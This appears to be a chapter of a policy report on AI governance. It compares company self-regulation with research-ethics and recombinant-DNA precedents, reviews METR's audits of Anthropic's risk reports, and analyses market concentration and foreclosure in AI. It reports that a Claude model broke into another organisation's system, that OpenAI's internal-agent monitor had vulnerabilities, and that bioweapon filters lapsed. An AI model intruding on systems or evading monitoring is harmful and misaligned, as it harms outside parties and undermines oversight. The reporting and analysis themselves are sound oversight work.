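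## Ethical safeguards and who checks them

If a company could not pay for the damage it might cause, preventing the damage matters more than compensating for it. A safeguard is a rule or procedure meant to prevent such damage. Governments can make safeguards a condition of funding, professions can expect them of their members, and companies can promise to follow them.

| Source of the safeguard | Who must follow it | Who checks | Cost of breaking it |
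|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on public money | Institutions that take the money | Review boards and the funding agency | Loss of funding |
| Professional norm | Members of the profession | Colleagues, journals and employers | Loss of reputation, sometimes of a licence |
| Company promise | The company that made it | Whoever the company lets in | Bad publicity, or a lawsuit if the promise misled people |

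### Research on people

The American rules on research with human subjects owe much to an abuse that the government itself funded. From 1932, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them their diagnosis. It withheld penicillin even after the drug became the standard treatment. The study ended only after the press exposed it in 1972. Congress passed the National Research Act two years later, and most federal agencies that fund such research now follow a shared set of rules, the Common Rule.

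An institution that wants federal money for research on people must promise in writing to follow these rules. A review board of at least five people, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution, examines studies before they start. Researchers normally need the participants' informed consent. The board can halt a study, and a federal office can suspend research across the whole institution. In July 2001 that office stopped nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study. The suspension lasted only a few days, but many studies had to pass a new review before they could resume.

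Most members of a typical board work for the institution whose research they review, so their review is partly self-policing too. The difference is that the government decides who must sit on the board and can act when the board fails.

The Common Rule does not generally apply to research that companies fund themselves. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users to see whether emotions spread between them. The journal that published the results later noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the rule. Congress can close such gaps by law, as it did for drug trials, which require a review board regardless of who funds them.

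ARPANET predated most of these conditions. When ARPA awarded the main contract in 1968, the Public Health Service already required ethical review for its own grants, but Congress had not yet passed the 1974 act. Today, a university might well have to submit ARPA's study of how people used the network to a review board. But the modern rules would not have covered the network itself, or what intelligence agencies might have done with it.

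### Recombinant DNA

A closer precedent for AI comes from the 1970s, when biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and worried that they might create a dangerous one. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments. Scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to agree on precautions, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these into guidelines. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned each of the rest to one of four levels of laboratory containment.

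An institution that broke the guidelines could lose its NIH funding. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and NIH withdrew some of his grants. An institution that takes any NIH support for recombinant DNA research must now follow the guidelines in all its work of that kind, including work that a company funds.

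The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies that took no NIH money. Congress considered several bills to extend them to industry in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. Instead, NIH invited companies to comply voluntarily and from 1980 reviewed their plans while protecting their trade secrets. Companies had reasons to cooperate, since an accident could have led to lawsuits and to the kind of legislation Congress had failed to pass. By contrast, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding in 1977 on every laboratory in the city, including privately funded ones.

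No public health disaster followed, and NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978. This is weak evidence for voluntary compliance, because the experiments also turned out less dangerous than many scientists had feared. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that the genetic engineering model might suit AI that is widely accessible but may pose great risks. It also stresses that successful governance needs a lasting consensus on norms, which the biologists had largely built before NIH wrote any rules.

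NIH could set norms for industry partly because it had funded much of the field, including the universities where the companies' scientists trained. No agency has that position in frontier AI. The Defense Department could in principle copy NIH by requiring OpenAI to apply a condition to all its models in return for a contract covering a few. But the contract is so small compared with OpenAI's other commitments that the company could turn it down.

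Professional norms are also weaker in AI. An engineer who approves an unsafe bridge can lose their licence, but AI researchers don't need one. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face, and that The New York Times reported the company ignored them. Berg's group had an advantage over these employees because the people asking for a pause also ran the laboratories.

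### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The Trump administration has relied on company promises, with little public money to attach conditions to and no federal law on frontier safety. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the four largest cloud providers, did not sign.

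Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four steps that companies training and deploying frontier models should take:

1. Run internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and stop models from hacking other systems.
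2. Have an internal team check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. Give an independent committee of the board the job of receiving reports from all these people and making sure the company acts on them.

Banks organise their risk controls in much the same way, and the design is sensible because each layer can catch mistakes in the one before it. But the four steps concern procedure, so a company could take them all and still release a dangerous model if its own controls allowed it.

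The commitment creates no legal duties and has no penalty. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're really going to be policing each other." He added that their companies would be at stake if something went wrong. A company would be at stake after a disaster that investigators could trace to it, but it has much less reason to worry about skipping a test when nobody outside would notice. Competitors can't see each other's internal controls well enough to report a skipped test.

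Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had previously promised to. According to the accord, it might later make sense to turn the steps into law. Trump said he would name someone within days to oversee the agreement, and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise".

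Anthropic has since taken one step that fits the third item on the list. On 15 October it announced that it was giving six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work, and that it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. But Amodei had promised such access before he went to the White House, so the Joint Commitment deserves little of the credit.

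### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are among the best evidence of what an invited outsider can achieve. Every few months Anthropic publishes a report on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The August 2026 edition rated the risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) as "low", up from "very low" in February.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", broadly the ability to do harm unnoticed. It also argues that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should cause little harm, and that undetected severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely. Even if these judgements are wrong, according to the report, monitoring and other defences would probably still prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases considered.

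Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public one, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

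METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples the company had withheld from the public also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

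METR's endorsement is qualified and may not hold for long. If the models are safe mainly because of what they can't do, the argument for their safety weakens with each more capable model. METR also could not confirm that the internal report described Anthropic's systems accurately, because the reviewers did not inspect the systems themselves.

METR had much better access for a separate study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff spent over eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

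Readers can't fully check that estimate. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot test it. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on the subject.

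The same access allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic about whether models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for the risk that AI will automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

Outside review has also led Anthropic to correct itself. In May METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. In August Anthropic was collecting transcripts to share with METR when it found a set that its own search for hacking incidents had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case found in these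 transcripts, from January, in which a Claude model had broken into another organisation's system. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no other case as serious.

### Rewriting the rules

An auditor can compare a company's conduct with its rules, but the company can change the rules. On 29 October 2026, for example, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

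OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions. Only OpenAI can set "root-level" rules, and neither the businesses that build on the models nor their users can override them, though users can switch off "user-level" rules. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the old and new texts and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the document similar overall. A new section asks models to support human oversight, correction and shutdown. A root-level rule also requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even if a task looks like a test, which is sensible after the attack on Hugging Face.

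In its Model Spec, OpenAI moved the rule that models should control and communicate their side effects from root level to user level. The change may matter little in practice, because users could already permit many side effects. But it shows that OpenAI can weaken the formal status of a safeguard without anyone else's approval. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company says it writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them.

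OpenAI published both versions, so critics could find the change within days. They would have more trouble showing that OpenAI had broken the Spec, because the company says its current models do not yet fully meet it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), which cites Reuters. A model's departure from the text may therefore reflect unfinished training rather than a broken promise.

Public rules change far more slowly. Federal agencies first asked for comments on modernising the Common Rule in 2011 and published the final version in January 2017. Although five and a half years would be far too long for rules on AI models, the delay gave universities, patients and companies a chance to object before the change took effect, and the agencies had to explain their decisions.

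A company's freedom to rewrite its safety commitments matters most when they become hard to keep. Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable, whatever its competitors did. The third version of the policy dropped this commitment. Critics quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) fault the company for the change, while Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's August report also lists updated thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. Early thresholds were partly guesses, so revising them can be right. But a threshold commits a company to little if the company can move it as its models approach it.

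### Have companies kept their promises?

Five of the six companies in the Joint Commitment had made similar promises to President Biden in 2023, including a promise to have outsiders test their models. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) recorded that the companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and could be stolen, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. These scores are limited evidence of conduct because they measure disclosure, so a company with excellent but secret security could score zero.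 But without disclosure, the public had no way to tell which companies had kept their promise to protect model weights.

It is easier to verify that a company has published a document. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies on severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. The deadline was a summit in February 2025. By March, twelve companies had published policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

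In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing capacity it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. Compute is the scarcest resource these companies have, and whatever is used for safety can't be used to train or run products. This makes Anthropic's decision to drop METR's check of Anthropic's compute more significant than it might seem.

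Companies can also fail to keep a promise without noticing. Anthropic uses automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons, but the filters did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that 133 million conversations were affected. Both the filters and Anthropic's risk reports are voluntary, and the public learned of the failure from the company's August report, months after the failure had ended.

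### Who should choose the auditor?

Defenders of self-regulation can point to its speed. The day before the White House meeting, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns without waiting for a regulator to investigate. Defenders also argue that the companies have the expertise and the access to their models. Trump said it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. The Tuskegee study also shows that government control does not guarantee ethical conduct.

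Amodei also argues that competition can create a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that it can build AI responsibly and others face pressure to match it. He says the effect is strongest when that company is at the frontier. He cites the strong biological safeguards on Anthropic's models, which he says have cost the company business. The argument is reasonable for safeguards that customers or governments notice. But it also gives every safety-minded company a reason to stay at the frontier, which means building more capable models as fast as its competitors do.

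METR took no money from Anthropic for the November study, only free use of its models. Payment is therefore not the main problem in its case, though the usual objection to auditors is that the company chooses and pays them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR still lacks independence, has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. One member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

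Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check. A captured auditor would hardly have called its host's report "far from adequate", or risked its future access by telling the public about redactions. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also spent three weeks inside OpenAI with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this.

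Gyges has a stronger case about authority, because companies decide how much METR sees. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts and other internal material. A year later, the reviewers of the misalignment section had only the internal report, while their colleagues on the other study had weeks of interviews and data. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but those supervisors answer to a regulator with legal powers, and a bank can't cancel an inspection halfway through.

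An experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, offers some evidence on how to choose auditors. Factories there had to hire private firms to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial in which the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and their factories cut their pollution.

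A similar scheme for AI would need a body to assign and pay evaluators, but the Joint Commitment leaves both tasks to the companies. The scheme would also need many more qualified evaluators than now exist. In Gujarat, a second inspector could check the first one's work by measuring the same chimney with the same instrument. Rechecking an AI evaluation would be harder because no comparable instrument exists for misalignment.

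## Concentration and market power at each layer

A company that neglects its safety promises or raises its prices risks losing business only if its customers can go elsewhere. In AI, customers' options vary greatly by layer. A software firm can choose among a dozen developers of AI models, but every manufacturer of the most advanced chips depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, the extreme case being a monopoly, where there is only one seller. It differs from market power, though people often treat the two as the same thing, and it is easier to measure. A firm with 90% of sales has little power over prices if a newcomer could quickly copy its product, or if it sells mostly to one customer that bargains hard. Even a firm with 20% can have a good deal of power if switching would be expensive for its customers.

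### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Four equal firms have 25% each, so their index is 4 × 625 = 2,500. A firm with 90% of a market contributes 8,100 points, and the total is between 8,100 and 8,200, depending on how the other firms divide the remaining 10%. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, a threshold equivalent to between five and six equal firms.

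In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the industry's supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) calculated the index for most layers as of July 2026. The table runs from downstream firms, which sell nearer to the final user, to the upstream firms that supply their inputs.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud services | 63% for the top three together | 1,410 |
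| AI chips | 86% | none given, but at least 7,396 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip's processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it, and market shares of 57%, 22% and 21% would give exactly the index in the table. Packaging joins the memory and processor into a working unit, and lithography machines print the circuits.

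For AI chips, Akimitsu reports only that one firm, evidently Nvidia, supplies about 86%. Squaring that share gives an index of 7,396. The packaging index is also just the leader's share squared, because Akimitsu omits the squares of small firms that the data do not list separately. The indices are therefore slight underestimates.

Akimitsu concludes that market concentration rises steadily up the supply chain. The pattern is less smooth when AI chips are included, because their memory comes from a less concentrated market than the chips do. Concentration changes most between the cloud and the chips it runs on.

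### From concentration to power over price

A dominant supplier can hurt its customers by charging more or by refusing to sell. How much a price rise hurts depends on the input's share of the customer's total cost. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers use in tiny amounts. If gallium made up 0.01% of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by only 0.01%. A cut in supply is the greater danger, and in 2024 China banned gallium exports to the United States.

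AI chips make up a large part of the cost of a data centre. Akimitsu cites an Epoch AI estimate that servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, so a 10% rise in server prices would raise that total by 6%.

Profit margins roughly indicate whether a firm uses its market power. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs. ASML, which has no competitor in its most advanced machines, kept about 51 cents in 2024. The comparison is imperfect because ASML also sells older machines that face competition. But ASML has only a handful of customers for its best machines, and it depends on them almost as much as they depend on it. Customers therefore do not necessarily pay the largest markup in the layer with the highest concentration index.

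### Where the market's boundary lies

The low figure for model usage depends heavily on its source. Akimitsu took it from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use many companies' models through one connection. On 20 July 2026, the largest provider had 19% of the usage there, and every other provider had less than 16%.

About 66% of the activity on OpenRouter went to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That share is unlikely to hold for AI use as a whole, and Akimitsu labels the figure a proxy. People who choose OpenRouter usually want to switch between models, so competition ought to look strong there. The data also leave out people who use ChatGPT directly and businesses that buy from OpenAI or Anthropic under their own contracts.

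Business customers buy in a more concentrated market. Besanson (2026) reports in *The Inference Bottleneck* that Anthropic has 32% of the business market for language model APIs, the interfaces that let other companies' software use a model. OpenAI has 25% and Google 20%. The squares of those three shares alone add up to 2,049 points (1,024 + 625 + 400), enough to make the market highly concentrated by the American standard.

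| How the market is drawn | HHI |
|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | about 490 |
| Usage on OpenRouter, by provider | about 1,150 |
| Business use through APIs, by provider | at least 2,049 |
| Frontier models released in 2026, by country | about 5,539 |

The first row counts releases, so a model that nobody uses weighs as much as ChatGPT's. The last row is based on only 23 models released by July. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 frontier models and American ones released 68. Those two shares give an index of about 4,040, which is still high, but it measures concentration by country rather than any company's power over its customers.

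The right boundary for a market depends on what a customer could realistically use instead. A start-up with a simple chatbot can change models in an afternoon. A company that has built a product around one model's features may need months, and a bank may be unwilling to send its data to a Chinese provider.

Similarly, the cloud figure measures revenue from all cloud services, including ordinary storage and web hosting, so it is a poor guide to how many providers could supply a laboratory with 100,000 AI chips in one place. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, adds that models from different developers may all run on the same cloud or the same company's chips. A customer who changes models may therefore still be paying the same infrastructure companies.

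### Why frontier AI may favour a few firms

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Local water supply is the usual example, because a second set of pipes would nearly double the cost without bringing anyone more water. If frontier AI were a natural monopoly, breaking up the leading company would make AI more expensive, and governments would have more reason to regulate the company's prices and terms instead.

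In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, designed a test for natural monopoly, which Coggle outlines in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*. They drew up general criteria, described how companies produce foundation models (the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT), adapted the criteria to that process and applied them to the market at the time. The study covers only trained models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, so its findings may not apply to chips or cloud services.

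Costs are central to any such test. Brookings' *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* describes the cost of producing a foundation model as high and the extra cost of deploying it as very low. Suppose a company spends $5 billion to train a model and $50 a year to serve each customer. If it has 200 million customers, its average cost per customer is $25 + $50 = $75. If two companies each train a model and split the customers evenly, the average rises to $100.

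The result changes if running the model costs more. At $500 a year per customer, the average cost is $525 with one company and $550 with two, so a monopoly would save less than 5%. Models that work on a task for hours use far more compute per customer than early chatbots did. The cost of training still keeps small firms out, but the argument that a single firm would be cheapest becomes much weaker.

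Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, also find economies of scope, meaning that one company can develop several models for different uses more cheaply than separate companies could. The cost of staying competitive rises quickly too. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a post about the same research, reports that compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, a developer needs almost 70 times as much after three years, though its spending rises less because chips improve.

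Scarcity gives large firms a further advantage because they can reserve chips and data centres years ahead. Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments secure supplies that a smaller company might not get at any price. Marciniak describes how this advantage can reinforce itself, as access to compute produces better models, which attract customers whose payments finance more compute.

AI may also speed up its own development. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, a wiki article on the paper, discusses an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a company uses its best model to build a better one and moves further ahead each time. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before makes the idea less speculative. But rivals use AI in their research too, so the loop creates a lasting lead only if the leader benefits more than they do.

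### Entry and rivalry

So far these forces have not produced a single dominant developer. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

The best models were also very close to one another. The leaderboard used the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of Δ points gives a model this chance of winning a comparison:

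P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

OpenAI's top model led Google's by 37 points, so it would win only about 55% of head-to-head comparisons. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

Prices also fell, with OpenAI cutting its price for a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. Korinek and Vipra compare the market to Bertrand competition, a model in which firms selling near-identical products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of supplying one more unit.

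Open-weight models strengthen this pressure because any company with suitable chips can run them and sell access. A closed developer then has to offer something better or charge little more than those companies do. The large share of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter suggests that customers who can easily switch use them.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib go further and argue that AI's technology makes a lasting monopoly difficult. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly*, Pascal's machine-written summary of their paper, gives two of their reasons: followers can catch up quickly, and user data matter less than they do for a search engine or social network, where each new user improves the service for the others.

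This evidence gives good reason to doubt that frontier AI is a natural monopoly today, but it is weaker evidence about the future. xAI's rapid rise shows that entry was possible for a founder with Musk's money and contacts, and even xAI now belongs to SpaceX. Prices close to running costs leave little to pay for training, so a developer needs investors who will fund losses or a parent company with other profits. Some investors may accept losses now because they expect market power later.

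Open-weight models also do not reduce dependence on chips. A company that moves from a closed model to an open one stops paying the developer but still needs hardware, most likely Nvidia's. Competition between models may even strengthen Nvidia's position by making AI cheaper and increasing demand for chips.

### When a supplier gains from degrading a rival's service

Foreclosure means using control of an input to deny rivals access to it or to worsen their terms. It can happen in AI because several developers sell model access to companies they compete with. Anthropic, for example, supplies models to coding tools such as Cursor, which compete with its own tool, Claude Code.

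Such a supplier can harm a rival without raising its price, by answering the rival's requests more slowly, limiting how many it accepts or holding back new features. Suppose the supplier earns $12 from each user of its own app and $2 from each of a rival's 100 users. If worse service drives 10 of those users to the supplier's app, it gains $120 and loses $20. But if the rival then takes its remaining 90 users to another supplier, the loss grows to $200, and the supplier would have done better to treat the rival fairly.

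Besanson turns this trade-off into a formal model with one supplier, several rival apps that depend on it, and consumers who choose among all the apps. The game has two stages:

1. The supplier sets its API price and decides how good a service to give its own app and the rivals. The rivals then decide whether to enter the market.
2. The apps' owners invest in their products and set prices, and consumers choose.

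The supplier gives its own app better service than its rivals when

α · m · S · (1 − S + s) > p · ρ · η / q

The left side is the supplier's gain from winning users. α is the part of an app's quality that depends on the AI service, m is the supplier's profit margin on its own app, S is that app's market share, and s is each rival's market share. The right side is the API revenue at stake: p is the API price, ρ is the probability that a rival enters, η is how strongly entry responds to the quality of service, and q is the quality that rivals receive. Besanson treats a rival's departure to another supplier as part of η.

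The supplier is more likely to discriminate against rivals if its own app is very profitable, and less likely if the API brings in a lot of revenue or rivals can easily leave. Part of the gap in service quality comes from the supplier improving its own app's service, so unequal service does not by itself prove that the supplier made anyone else's worse.

Besanson then applies the model to real companies and, on a scale from 0 to 1, puts the gap in service at 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and about 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. Besanson chose several of the inputs by judgement, so these figures are not measurements. Besanson presents them as a comparison of risks.

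The figure for Google does not follow even from those inputs. With the paper's cost parameter of 1, the gap is the left side minus the right. Google has an α of 0.8, a margin of 0.4 and 20 rivals, so the left side cannot exceed about 0.084 whatever its market share. Solving the model's equations for q gives about 0.19, which makes the right side about 0.20. The condition fails, and on these numbers Google would have no reason to favour its own app.

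The paper's ranking of companies therefore deserves little weight, as does its central estimate that discrimination costs society $66 billion a year. That estimate also depends on an assumed loss of $8 to $25 per user. The trade-off remains sound and helps identify where an investigator should look.

Coding tools are one such place. Anthropic earns about 80% of its revenue from businesses and its API, so it has a strong reason to treat API customers well. But Claude Code has grown quickly, and each developer who moves to it from a rival tool may become more valuable to Anthropic. Besanson found no public evidence of preferential treatment as of April 2026.

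Outsiders would have trouble detecting whether an AI company had deliberately diverted compute from a product, because a capacity shortage would look much the same. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, developers complained that the previous version had become worse, and some suspected the company of diverting compute to other models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. As a test, Besanson proposes sending identical requests through a company's own app and its API for several months and comparing the speed, errors and limits.

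A supplier can also withhold its best model from most customers. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to about 12 partners. Withholding a better model could give a company an advantage that rivals cannot match by improving their own service. But there was a plausible safety reason for this restriction, and the partners included Google and Microsoft, which suggests the aim was not to weaken competitors.

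The model's main limitation is that it assumes a single supplier. Besanson acknowledges that three large companies sell to businesses and that software for switching between models is spreading. Both make foreclosure less profitable. The argument applies better to cloud computing and chips, where customers have fewer alternatives and take longer to switch.

### The partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers

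The best evidence on that part of the market comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition and consumer protection agency. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to hand over internal documents about three partnerships. Microsoft invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. FTC staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

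In return for their investments, the cloud providers received large ownership stakes and shares of the developers' revenue, and the developers promised to spend much of the money on their partner's cloud. Anthropic's 2023 contract with Amazon, for example, reportedly required it to spend $4 billion over five years. The providers therefore took less risk than the size of their investments suggests. One noted in an internal document that it could resell the capacity if its partner failed.

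Some contracts also limited what the developers could do with their own models. At least one developer effectively could not release a new model before its partner's cloud offered it, or sell a substantially better version directly. OpenAI had to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider.

Even without such a clause, moving would have been slow. OpenAI's public code suggests that it was still transferring work to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the partnership began. Amazon and Google rent out their own chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that relies on those chips would have to replace them when it changed clouds. Nvidia's chips are also hard to leave because its programming software, CUDA, works only with them.

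The cloud providers also learned a great deal about companies they compete with. At least one had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. One document described a partnership as a bridge until the provider's own model was competitive. Staff found that one provider viewed its partner's weekly revenue trends, which could help it decide which products to imitate.

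Other developers may have had less compute as a result. In 2023 one provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. Another document contains a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips. These documents are evidence of a shortage that hurt small developers, but they do not show that a provider withheld chips to protect its partner. A provider with no investment in AI might also favour its largest customers in a shortage.

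Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the agency's press release that such partnerships can create lock-in and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". The staff were more cautious, saying that judging the effect on competition would require evidence from other companies. They examined only three partnerships and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They also blacked out many details to protect trade secrets, so readers often cannot tell which company a finding concerns.

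### How the partnerships have changed

The terms began to change within days of the study's release. At Stargate's launch, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity, keeping only a right to match other offers. It gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. According to KubeDojo's *The Monopoly*, an amendment in April 2026 made Microsoft the primary partner of OpenAI rather than the exclusive one and gave Microsoft a non-exclusive licence.

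Microsoft has also sought models from other companies. Besanson reports that Microsoft began offering Claude in one of its products in September 2025, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and by March 2026 let customers choose Claude in its main office assistant. Anthropic, which already used the clouds of Amazon and Google, agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

OpenAI and Anthropic can now bargain with several cloud providers, so the FTC staff's concern about exclusive contracts has become less pressing. Their concern about ownership remains just as pressing, because Microsoft holds stakes in both companies and Google has invested in Anthropic while competing with it. An investor in two rivals has less reason to deny either one compute, but it also has less to gain from a price war between them.

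OpenAI has meanwhile agreed to use only Nvidia's chips in the first phase of the Ohio campus. The chip market is far more concentrated than the cloud market, so an exclusive chip deal could do more to keep competitors out. OpenAI has kept some alternatives by ordering chips from AMD and designing its own with Broadcom, but few smaller developers could afford to do the same.

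## What competition law can reach

Nvidia's 86% share of the AI chip market and its high profit margins are legal. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, allows companies to be dominant but restricts how they become dominant and what they do with that position. Authorities have three main tools for enforcing those limits.

### The three tools

| Tool | What the authority must show | What it can do |
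|---|---|---|
| Merger review | The deal is likely to reduce competition substantially | Stop the deal, or accept it if the companies sell a business or change their conduct |
| Action against abuse of dominance | The company is dominant and used improper means to gain, keep or exploit that position | Order or seek an end to the conduct, fines in the EU, occasionally a break-up |
| Market investigation | Something about the market harms competition, even if nobody broke the law | In Britain, rules on contracts and prices, or the forced sale of a business |

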